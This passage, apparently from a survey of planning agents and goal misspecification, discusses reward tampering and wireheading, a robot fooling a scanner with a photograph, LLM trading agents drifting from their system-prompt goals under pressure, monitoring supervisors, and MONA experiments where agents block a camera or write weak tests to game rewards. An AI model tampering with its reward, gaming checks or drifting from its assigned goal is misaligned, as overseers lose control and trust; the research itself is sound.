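where B is the agent's probability for each inner state. Tampering drops out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by it. The proof takes three lines, and nearly all the work is in the condition. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample where utility is the reward that the agent would see after any tampering. This is also a function of the state, and it gives the highest score to states where the agent has fixed the signal at its maximum.

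So designers have to define utility on the right part of the state, which can be hard in a learned model. As long as nobody has fooled the scanner, "the crate is at the station" and "the scanner reports a crate at the station" are true at the same times. A model can represent both with one state, and a score attached to that state works well. Once the robot learns that a photograph fools the scanner, the model needs two states, and the goal is as ambiguous as it was for the bench and the floor. If both states keep the old score, the robot will use the photograph whenever that takes fewer moves.

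Everitt and Hutter propose a safeguard for models whose states the designers can't read. The agent learns the utility function from its rewards, but it may take an action only if its forecast of the reward it will see matches the forecast based on its current beliefs about the utility function. Suppose a chess agent can receive three different rewards and has no idea which positions win. Its beliefs about the utility function give a 1/3 probability of receiving a reward of 1 in any position, but it can predict that tampering would almost certainly produce that reward. These forecasts disagree, so the agent may not tamper. The guarantee holds only if the two forecasts agree whenever there is no tampering, and how to ensure this is still an open question.

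The retraining problem can also arise for the agent in Hibbard's paper. Designers can't write a goal in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to something in the model it learns. Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing, and that the match may change as the agent learns. His proof that the agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function doesn't cover updates to the model, which the agent makes automatically from past observations. The agent could therefore keep its utility function and still end up with a different goal.

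In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers the complaint that his approach needs an accurate model by saying that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is true, but while a robot can often discover an error about an object by observing what the object does, it can't learn from observing the crates that its designers meant the bench. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard accepts that a utility function built on an approximate model could lead an AI to violate its design intention, but still considers model-based utility the best option.

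### What the designer believes about the agent

A stated goal can differ from what the person wants even if the agent's model is accurate and never changes, because the person relies on a model too when stating it. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good tea but either forgot to say so or didn't realise that the robot might use poor leaves.

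Their definition covers planning problems without chance events, in which a goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Let D_R be the robot's model of what its actions do, I_R its starting state, and T(π, I_R, D_R) the set of facts that are true after it carries out plan π. The stated goal G_H is misaligned with the person's real goal G* if there is some plan π for which

$$T(\pi, I_R, D_R) \supseteq G_H \quad\text{but}\quad T(\pi, I_R, D_R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

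The robot could follow a plan that does everything the person asked for without giving them what they wanted. One such plan is enough, even if the robot happens to choose a better one.

Whether a goal is misaligned therefore depends on what the robot can do. "Make tea" is a safe instruction if every tea leaf within the robot's reach is good, but it becomes misaligned if an upgrade lets the robot open a cupboard with poor leaves in it. The definition assumes the robot's model is correct, so it leaves out cases where the model is also wrong.

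People don't mention what they can't imagine going otherwise, such as that tea should contain water, so asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't solve the problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the person describe a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea. The robot can't climb, but it can simulate the plan in the person's model of the robot and list the facts the person expects to be true at the end. The real goal must be in that list. If the robot can make the whole list true in its own way, it does so without asking any questions.

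Otherwise, the robot asks about one fact at a time, such as whether using the ladder matters. It chooses questions partly by looking for detours in the person's plan. Fetching a ladder wastes effort if the person will drink any tea, but it makes sense if they want the good leaves. In the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average.

The method needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. In the others it often had to ask about most of the list, especially in the block-stacking problems, where the lists were short. Mechergui and Sreedharan created the simulated person's beliefs by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the robot's model and removing one fact from each goal, though real misunderstandings may be less tidy. The method also assumes that the robot knows what the person believes about it and that both describe the world with the same facts. If a retrained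 robot distinguishes bench from floor while the person thinks only of "the station", the list won't include the question that matters.

### The dispute over LeCun's architecture

In the architecture that LeCun (2022) presented, a perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and an actor searches for the best series of actions. A cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" in each predicted state, using a built-in intrinsic cost and a critic that learns to estimate later costs. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. LeCun (2023) calls this "objective-driven AI". Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes a passage from LeCun's position paper in which LeCun contrasts behaviour driven by intrinsic objectives with behaviour driven by fixed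 programs or external rewards.

LeCun claims that such an agent would be "controllable and steerable". Its structure gives some support for this, because the agent chooses actions that it predicts will lead to low-cost states, so designers can change its behaviour by changing the cost. They can also check which predicted state led to a decision, although the state may be hard to interpret if it is a long list of learned numbers.

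Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that the design may lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem with the intrinsic cost. Designers have to choose a cost that captures what they want, and the critic then has to learn from it correctly.

This danger exists even when every module works as designed. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot want it to act in the staff's interest, so they add a cost for every frown the model predicts its camera will record. The robot can lower this cost by helping people or by taking routes that keep them out of view. If avoiding them gives a lower total cost, the robot will do that. The critic also introduces estimation errors, as does any learned value function, such as TD-MPC2's. If the intrinsic cost stays fixed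 while the world model keeps learning, retraining can change what the cost refers to.

LeCun and Byrnes could both be right about steering, since an agent that reliably minimises its cost function is easy to steer for anyone who can write the right one. They disagree about how hard it is to write. LeCun sees AI safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe, whereas Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write the cost function. The architecture alone can't settle this. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests design changes that might meet Byrnes's objections, and adds that looking for faults in such proposals is good practice for researchers even if nobody builds them.

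Another argument, from online forums on AI safety, applies to any planner of this kind. The planner optimises its model's predictions, which improves outcomes in the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the model were perfect, a powerful search for high-scoring predicted states would also find high-scoring states in the world. But when the model is imperfect, the search may find a plan that works only in the model, as Tian and colleagues found. An agent could even have information about where its model is wrong and still maximise the predicted score, because the score doesn't reward using that information.

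An agent with a bad goal could do significant harm even with a poor model, since people and companies achieve a great deal with poor models by trying things and learning from the results. A company can keep lowering its tax bill without an accurate model of how the tax authority will respond to each scheme, because it can drop the schemes that fail and repeat the ones that work. An agent that updates its model after every failure can improve in the same way, and it will get better at whatever its scoring function rewards, whether or not the designers intended it.

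## Goal drift in language-model agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by letting its output operate tools, such as a web browser or a trading account, and adding the results to its input. This input is the agent's context. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions, and grows with every action and result.

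Some of these agents plan much like a receding-horizon controller. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one for websites, built from two language models. The planner writes a short list of steps, and the executor turns the next step into a click or some typing. The planner then writes a new list based on the current page, its earlier plans and the actions so far. For example, if the task is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the planner can't name that person until the executor has opened the list of contributors.

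On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 website tasks, replanning after every step raised the success rate from 43.6% to 53.9%. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because Erdogan and colleagues also trained the replanning version on examples of revised plans.

### A plan made of text

Language-model agents run a similar loop to other planning agents, but most of the planning formula doesn't apply to them. The model doesn't score thousands of candidate plans or write down the state it expects after each step. Its forecasts are mostly implicit in the steps it chooses. For example, "sort the results by price" assumes that the page will have a way to sort them. A language model has no separate map that an engineer could inspect, as they could when comparing a robot's map with the warehouse. Developers can ask the model for a prediction, but it may not have used that prediction to choose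 its action.

A language-model agent's next action depends on its whole context, including its own earlier actions and remarks. By contrast, two controllers with the same model, objective and estimate of the current state will make the same plan, however they reached that state. The agent's context can preserve facts that the current page doesn't show, such as whether it has already submitted a form, but it can also preserve mistakes and habits.

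*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways for such an agent to lose its goal. In commitment drift, the goal no longer appears in later contexts. In binding drift, the goal and its object are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. Repeating the order "deliver the blue crate" would help a warehouse robot whose context no longer contained it, but might not help one that still had the order and had lost track of which crate it meant.

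### A trading agent under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep to a goal when other people argue for a different one. Each agent managed a simulated investment portfolio, with a system prompt that set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received new stock data and could buy and sell. It also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that the fund was falling short of what a pension scheme needed. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

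The main score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, in the baseline run (b) and the run under pressure (e). If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Subtracting from the baseline excludes mistakes the agent would make without the pressure.

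When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for low emissions. A firmer prompt, instructing the agent to treat the stated goal as its only one and ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. In another test, the agent pursued profits as a temporary goal and then had to return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. All the models were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

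At the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini stated a goal that differed from its original one in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. An agent that had only misjudged its trades would probably still have stated its original goal. However, each agent answered in the same context in which it had traded, so it may have inferred a goal from its recent actions.

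Three further experiments looked for the cause.

- **Length.** One long message, which repeated a single token, replaced the record of the temporary phase. Drift was mostly much lower than with the real record, so the distance from the system prompt doesn't explain it.
- **Imitation.** Random text replaced the agent's own past replies and tool calls. Drift rose with the number of these examples, which suggests that the agents copied the pattern. But an agent that produces random text has stopped working, not adopted another goal, and most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.
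- **Reasoning about the goal.** GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued a record written by GPT-4o mini, which it never did after its own. Most of these differences were not significant either.

### Taking over a drifted record

*Inherited Goal Drift* developed the last of these experiments with newer models. It tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, alongside GPT-4o mini. Its drift score measures the agent's current portfolio:

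$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in stocks that fit the goal} - \text{money in stocks that don't}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. If it later sells the wrong stocks and buys the right ones, its score returns to 0.

Under the original pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps. The newer models then continued a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the profit goal.

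Imitation may not be the whole explanation, because a model that inherits the earlier agent's record also inherits its stocks. The model's score stays above zero until it sells them, even if it invests all new money correctly. After a temporary goal of 32 steps, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when told in the prompt that the budget included stocks it already held. A cleaner test of imitation would give a model the same portfolio without the record of how the earlier agent acquired it.

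A model's earlier actions can also keep it from adopting a new goal. In another experiment, each model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Such slow adjustment can be easy to miss. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* notes that agents with a high overall success rate can still recover poorly when a user changes the objective mid-conversation.

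The results also show that a model can resist competing instructions but still imitate its past behaviour, or the reverse. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next and was fairly good at resisting the user, but it was bad at resisting a record of behaviour that conflicted with the system prompt. The Gemini models could abandon their past behaviour but usually followed the user.

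The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The paper suggests that sorting patients is simpler than trading. The effect may also be weaker because an agent can correct the whole queue by sorting it once, whereas a trader has to sell each old holding. There seems to be no direct replication with newer models.

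### Losing the place in a plan

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, describe a failure that looks more like a planning error. An agent had to reduce the price of a product in an online shop by 10%. It calculated the new price correctly and typed it in. But instead of saving the change, it reduced the price again, and kept doing so until it reached its limit of 30 steps. If an agent takes 10% off the displayed price each time, a $100 product would cost about $35 after ten cuts.

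This agent wrote a new plan at every step. Zambrano and colleagues attribute such loops to confusion about which step the agent has reached. The wording of the task may have made it harder to keep track. An agent told to set the price to $90 can check the page to see whether it has finished. If it is told to "reduce the price by 10%", a page showing $90 could mean that the cut has been made or that the price still has to drop to $81, so the agent has to remember what it has done. Each new plan left saving for a later step, just as the agent with the two-step horizon always planned to stop later, but the cause here was a mistake about the past rather than inconsistent preferences.

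The same kind of mistake can make an agent do too little. Another agent had to find the walking time between two universities. It entered the places and selected walking as the travel mode, then treated the step "click the Go button" as complete without having clicked the button. It waited for the results until it ran out of turns.

These are individual cases, and the paper gives no rate for them. It compares agents that replanned at every step with pairs of models in which a planner wrote one fixed plan and an executor followed it. The comparison used 158 difficult tasks, with five attempts at each. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and plans written as lists, the replanning agent solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, and the fixed-plan pair solved 5.7%. But on the tasks each had solved at least once, the replanning agent succeeded in 39% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the fixed-plan pair.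 Across all attempts, the success rates were 3.7% and 3.0%, too close to show that either method was better.

### Progress that stops

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that have to find the right tools as they go. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and each task takes at least five tool calls. An agent searches for tools, calls them to get intermediate facts such as an order number, and uses those facts in later calls. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final answer in 51.9% of tasks.

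Liu and colleagues count a tool call as progress if it produces a new fact needed on at least one route to the answer. They label a failed run "irrecoverable drift" if the agent made some progress, then made one or more further calls, none of which made progress. This category contains 72.4% of GPT-5.4's classified failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

The label describes an agent that gets stuck, which can happen without a change in its goal. The classification may also make recovery look rarer than it is, because it covers only failed runs and leaves out agents that went off course, recovered and finished the task. Across four models, agents that resumed progress and still failed accounted for 3.0% of the failures.

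In failed runs, the agent had already found at least one tool that could have helped before 78% of its unproductive calls, so missing tools don't explain most of the failures. It tended to choose tools from its latest searches, but in 44.7% of cases the useful one had appeared more than two searches earlier. The agent may have forgotten the older tools or misjudged what they would do, and its choices alone don't show which.

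Another experiment gives clearer evidence of errors about the environment. Liu and colleagues replaced some necessary tools with faulty ones and varied only how they failed. Some returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and some silently returned a useless value, such as "tuna" for a refund's status. Silent failures reduced accuracy the most for every model tested. The agents were also more likely to use the bad values in later calls. They had the right goal but relied on a tool description that was no longer true.

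### When errors lead to more errors

A mistake in the context can also make the next mistake more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. It differs from the compounding errors of an ordinary world model. If a robot's wheels slip on 1% of its moves, for example, earlier slips don't make later ones more likely.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and every earlier error in its context adds another percentage point. The expected number of errors after t steps is then

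$$1.01^t - 1$$

which is 1.7 after 100 steps and about 19 after 300. Without self-conditioning, the numbers would be 1 and 3. If the agent sees only its ten most recent steps, its error rate settles at about 1.1%, and it makes only slightly more than three errors in 300 steps.

The paper tested this remedy by keeping only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context. Shorter contexts significantly improved the model's performance and kept it accurate for longer. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect, and taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped.

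The remedy worked because each step of the task needed only recent information. An agent that forgot its earlier steps could cut a price twice, and an agent in *PlanBench-XL* would lose track of useful tools it had found several searches earlier. Deleting old text is therefore safe only if something else preserves the facts the agent still needs.

Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, attribute goal drift to small execution errors that accumulate and take the agent away from the original intention. In their system, one model chooses sub-goals and another carries them out. They train the second model through interaction with the environment so that it can learn to correct its own errors. This could reduce drift caused by execution errors, but the second model would still pursue a badly chosen sub-goal.

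### Forecasts of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −1, such an agent would expect to gain 0.54 per attempt but would lose 0.56 on average.

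More information didn't reliably improve the agent's estimates of success. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. Prompts that asked the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tracked models' confidence as they worked through real software problems. As they progressed, most OpenAI models became modestly better at telling success from failure, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident. On repeated tasks, however, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their successes and failures and became less overconfident.

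Measurements of foresight can also mislead. A common one, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen step from a successful attempt has a higher confidence score than one from a failed attempt. Random guessing gives 0.5. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small untrained agent doing simulated household tasks scored 0.78 over all its steps, even though it gave every task exactly a 50% chance of success before its first action.

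Such a result can arise when failed attempts last longer than successful ones. Most late steps then come from failed attempts, so an agent whose confidence simply falls with time will score well. The paper therefore recommends comparing agents at the start of a task, where a score based only on the step number does no better than guessing.

Predicting success is only one part of a self-forecast. An agent might correctly expect to fail without foreseeing that it will start buying the wrong stocks. None of these figures measures how often overconfidence leads to drift.

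### Which failures come from wrong forecasts

If a wrong forecast causes drift, correcting it should stop the drift, whereas drift caused by imitation should stop when the record is changed, even if the agent's expectations stay the same. The best-known experiments on goal drift provide little evidence about imperfect world models, because the trading agents had accurate stock data and the researchers varied the messages, prompts and records, not the agents' forecasts.

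| Result | Most likely cause | Evidence of a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agents drift under pressure | Competing requests, since a firmer prompt nearly stops the drift | None |
| Newer models continue a drifted record | Imitation, and for GPT-5-mini an unclear instruction to sell | None |
| An agent cuts a price repeatedly | A wrong belief about the steps it has taken | Indirect: the error concerns past steps, but it spoils the next plan |
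| Agents trust tools that fail silently | A wrong belief about what the tools do | Good: only the tools' behaviour changed |
| Agents stop making progress with useful tools available | Unclear | Cannot tell |
| Agents expect to succeed and fail | Unclear | Good, but without a measured effect on drift |

The silent tool failures are the closest match to a robot with a wrong map, because the agent gets poor results while its objective stays the same. The trading agents that drifted are more likely to have changed their goal, especially those that stated a different one. A better world model would probably help the agent with faulty tools more than the agent that follows a persuasive email.

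Researchers could test directly whether wrong predictions cause drift by having the agent predict the result of each action before taking it. They could then return to the point where it began to drift, correct the prediction and let it continue. If it still drifted, they could restore the original prediction and instead remove the earlier actions that strayed from the goal from its context.

### A supervisor that intervenes

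Developers can sometimes correct drift without knowing its cause. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a second language model to watch an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and to intervene when necessary. In a typical failure, the agent's first search for a film found the actress it needed to identify, but it searched for the film three more times instead of moving on.

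After each step, the supervisor makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene. Its priority score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A high score usually triggers a slower stage, in which the supervisor reasons about the situation and writes an intervention.

Training shows the supervisor where intervention matters. From a chosen point in a task, the researchers let the agent continue several times without help and several times after different interventions. If the average result is 0.4 without help, and 0.8 and 0.2 after two different interventions, the priority of that point is the average change in either direction:

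$$\frac{|0.8-0.4| + |0.2-0.4|}{2} = 0.3$$

The quick judgement learns to rank such points above those where intervention changes little, and the slower stage learns to prefer the intervention that led to 0.8.

On seven sets of questions, the trained supervisor raised the average F1 score from 42.70 to 49.36, with 0.93 interventions per task. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with a maximum of 100. An untrained supervisor gained only 1.84 points. Shen and colleagues found that intervening during the work was more effective here than training the same model to write a plan at the start, which gained about 3 points, or to check the answer at the end, which gained about 2.

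The supervisor also helped agents it had not trained with, raising the scores of three other language models by 5.9 to 15.8 points. On harder tasks that needed live web searches, it raised average accuracy on two benchmarks and left it unchanged at 49.5% on a third.

A poor supervisor can make a multi-agent system perform worse. In a system of five agents with different roles, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points and raised the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points.

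These experiments measured answer quality, not drift itself. The supervisor was also a newer, slightly larger model than the agent it watched, so some of its interventions may have supplied knowledge or reasoning that the agent lacked. The comparison with planning and checking partly controls for this, since the same model did all three jobs. But the comparison doesn't show how a supervisor would perform when it shares the agent's mistaken beliefs, for example about a tool that has silently failed.

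## Choosing how far to plan and when to replan

A supervisor corrects drift after it has begun, but designers can also make it less likely in advance through three easily confused settings. The planning horizon, H, is how many steps the agent looks ahead. K is how many steps of each plan it carries out before replanning. M is how many steps of later reward are credited to an action during training. The warehouse robot might look ten moves ahead (H = 10), replan after every two moves (K = 2) and have learned from rewards that came up to fifty moves after an action (M = 50).

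| Setting | What a larger value buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps looked ahead (H) | Plans can include slow or indirect routes | More prediction error and more computation |
| Steps carried out per plan (K) | Less computation and fewer changes of direction | The agent acts longer on an old forecast |
| Steps of reward in training (M) | The agent can learn strategies that pay off late | Some of those strategies may be long ways of cheating a bad reward |

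### How far to look ahead

The safe-horizon theorem favours short plans when the model is poor, but a plan can also be too short to score reliably. Alrasheed and colleagues had a learned model rank an expert's actions against 100 random sequences, using a goal image from twenty steps later. Averaged over four tasks, about a third of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the model predicted only five steps, and none did when it predicted all twenty. On a drawer-closing task, the five-step scores were worse than chance, with 75% to 95% of the random sequences beating the expert's.

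Ranking an expert's sequence against 100 random ones is an easier test than searching for a plan. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a working planner that replanned after every step, without changing its trained model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, three of the four agents did 9% to 86% worse than at the usual 6, and planning took three to five times as long.

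Long forecasts can also lose the information that the planner needs. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a simple classifier read a task-relevant signal from a driving agent's internal state. Its AUROC was 0.85 when the state came from a real observation and 0.71 after fifteen imagined steps. Disagreement among the agent's ensemble of predictors gave no useful warning, since it scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, about the same as guessing.

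### Scoring a step the agent never reaches

Many planners score a plan only by the state it should reach at step H, then carry out only the first K steps and plan again. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026) that the score then applies to a step the controller never directly executes. An agent can fail for this reason even if its world model is good enough for the task.

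For example, suppose the packing station is five squares away, and the robot plans 10 moves ahead (H = 10) but replans after five (K = 5). It scores each plan by how far it would be from the station after the tenth move. Going straight there and then waiting for five moves ties with waiting for five moves and then going, because both plans end at the station. If the robot picks the second plan, it waits for five moves, then replans and faces the same tie again.

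Vesessook and Yang tested two fixes. The first scores the plan at step K, where the agent will stop and replan. In the example, this gives the first plan a distance of 0 and the second a distance of 5. This fix restored performance on TwoRoom and on PushT, where the agent pushes an object to a target position and angle. The second fix adds up the distance at every step, which gives 10 for the first plan and 35 for the second. It substantially restored performance on a broader set of standard tasks.

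Neither repair is enough when the agent has to move away from the goal first. Suppose the station is two squares away behind a wall, and the only door is six squares to the side. The detour takes fourteen moves. After five, the robot is seven squares from the station, ignoring the wall, compared with two if it had stayed put. Scoring at step K therefore keeps it at the wall. Running costs also keep it there unless the horizon is at least 31 steps, because the distances along the detour add up to 61 and waiting adds only 2 per step.

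Vesessook and Yang found the same weakness on Far Door, a version of TwoRoom that they held out from training. Among planners that used a single score, including those with a learned terminal value, the best succeeded 26.5% of the time. Systems that chose a waypoint and left a local controller to reach it succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. In the warehouse, the waypoint would be the door, and every sideways move would bring the robot closer to it.

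Nearest retrieval, which presumably looks up the most similar case in the recorded data, also performed well, so some of the gain from waypoints may come from having good examples to copy. The comparison doesn't show that waypoints helped the agent use the world model better.

*GEMS* (2026) avoids the mismatch by design. Its planner aims for a subgoal, fifteen steps ahead by default, and carries out all fifteen steps before picking a new subgoal, so the step it scores is also the last one it executes. However, the planner doesn't correct its course during those fifteen steps.

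Systems vary widely in how much of a plan they carry out. The controller in *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) carries out all 25 actions of its plan, while the main version of *LePlanner* (2026) carries out one block of actions and replans. These differences make success rates hard to compare, even on the same task. Vesessook and Yang want researchers to report the replanning interval and the scored step along with model quality.

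Developers can also test the model separately from the score. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) repeatedly restores a simulator to the same state and runs a different action sequence each time. This shows whether the model ranks the sequences correctly, which average prediction error doesn't. Running the test at both step K and step H would show whether a planner fails because its predictions are wrong or because it uses the prediction from the wrong step.

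### When to make a new plan

The simplest rules are to replan after every step or after every K steps. An agent can also keep its plan until something goes wrong, or learn when to drop it.

Frequent replanning limits how long the agent relies on a wrong prediction. The planners in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) discard their earlier search whenever they replan and start again from the new observation, to stop model errors from accumulating. But if an agent plans from scratch at every step, nothing commits it to finishing the plan it began.

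In *Enter the Void*, Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025) built a planner that learns when to keep its plan. It extends Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model. The planner simulates 256 futures and picks one that combines high predicted reward with high uncertainty, because its purpose is to explore. At every step, a small second policy sets the probability that the agent will replace its plan. Sundar and colleagues square this probability to discourage replanning, so 0.5 becomes 0.25.

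The agent came to keep each plan for two or three steps on average, and occasionally for eight to twelve. A version that replanned at every step kept changing course and did worse, both in a 3D maze and in the survival game Crafter. Keeping plans longer sometimes helped, for instance where movement was smooth, but the results were less stable overall.

An explorer has more reason to dither than a delivery robot because it seeks whatever is uncertain, and each observation can change what that is, whereas the robot's packing station stays in place. The version that replanned at every step also trained for 10% fewer steps because it ran more slowly. The experiment therefore supports short commitments for exploration, but it doesn't establish what K should be for other agents.

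*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing agent that uses failed predictions to decide when to replan. EMPA learns the rules of a simple video game as a small program, plans with them and compares the real state with the predicted one after every action. It replans if its own position, or that of a dangerous object within three squares, differs from the prediction. It ignores other errors, such as a harmless object moving unexpectedly on the far side of the screen.

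The rule only works once the model is fairly good. Early predictions almost always fail, so EMPA watches for fifteen steps at the start of a new game before it tries to move. On 79 of 90 games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. But Tsividis and colleagues only tested removing various parts of the planner and the exploration system. They didn't test a different replanning rule, so it is unknown how much the rule contributed.

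### When commitment helps and when it preserves a mistake

Dithering can be expensive. Suppose the robot stands midway between two packing stations, each n squares away, and random errors in its predicted scores are so large that every new plan is equally likely to go left or right. If it replans after every move, it takes n² moves on average to reach a station. If it carries out K moves of each plan, and K divides n evenly, the average is

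$$\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^2 \times K = \frac{n^2}{K}$$

With n = 10, that is 100 moves for K = 1, 20 for K = 5 and 10 for K = 10. Either station would work, so the robot loses nothing by keeping its first choice.

Committing to a plan is harmful in the aisle with the missing wall. A robot that carries out all six moves pushes against the wall three times. If it replans only after a failed prediction, it pushes once, finds itself on the wrong square and makes a new plan. With the same rule, the robot between the stations would also reach one of them in ten moves, because every move succeeds as predicted.

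Applying the three rules to agents from earlier sections shows where each one breaks down. As before, none of these agents corrects its model.

| Agent | Replans at every step | Completes each plan | Replans only after a failed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking robot on a slope | Stays 1 unit from the mark | Is 10 units away after its first plan | Stays 1 unit from the mark |
| Teel's controller with small disturbances | Moves away without limit | Stays close to the target | Stays close if it tolerates small errors |
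| Agent that weighs only two steps | Never collects | Collects 2/3 | Collects 2/3 |
| Agent that expects a false rise | Never collects | Collects after one step's delay | Never collects |

Committing to a plan helps Teel's controller and the two-step agent, which fail only because they abandon their plans, but it harms the parking robot. Replanning only after a prediction fails gives the better result in all three cases, provided the agent ignores errors too small to matter.

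The same rule fails for the agent that expects the payment to rise, because each new plan relies on the same bad forecast. When a prediction fails, the agent should therefore correct its model as well as its plan.

A robot can have good reason to replan even when its predictions about the plan are correct. A door may open onto a shorter route, or the staff may change the order. If the robot checks only its own position, it will miss these changes and carry out the old plan exactly. Designers have to give it separate triggers for such events, most importantly for a new instruction.

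### Training for one step at a time

An agent can also follow a long strategy without planning it as it acts, because training has already built the strategy into its policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later. If the reward is faulty, training can therefore teach the agent to cheat over several steps, and the designers may not recognise any single step as part of a cheat.

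Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to train the agent for one step at a time. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a cheat for a later step.

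MONA was tested in three environments. The simplest is Camera Dropbox, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both boxes in and collect the reward twice. With ordinary training, the move that blocks the camera gets credit for the extra reward. With MONA, it gets only the overseer's approval, which is low because blocking the camera doesn't help with the intended job. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original team's published data for a neural-network agent, the final cheating rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and zero with MONA.

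The other two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

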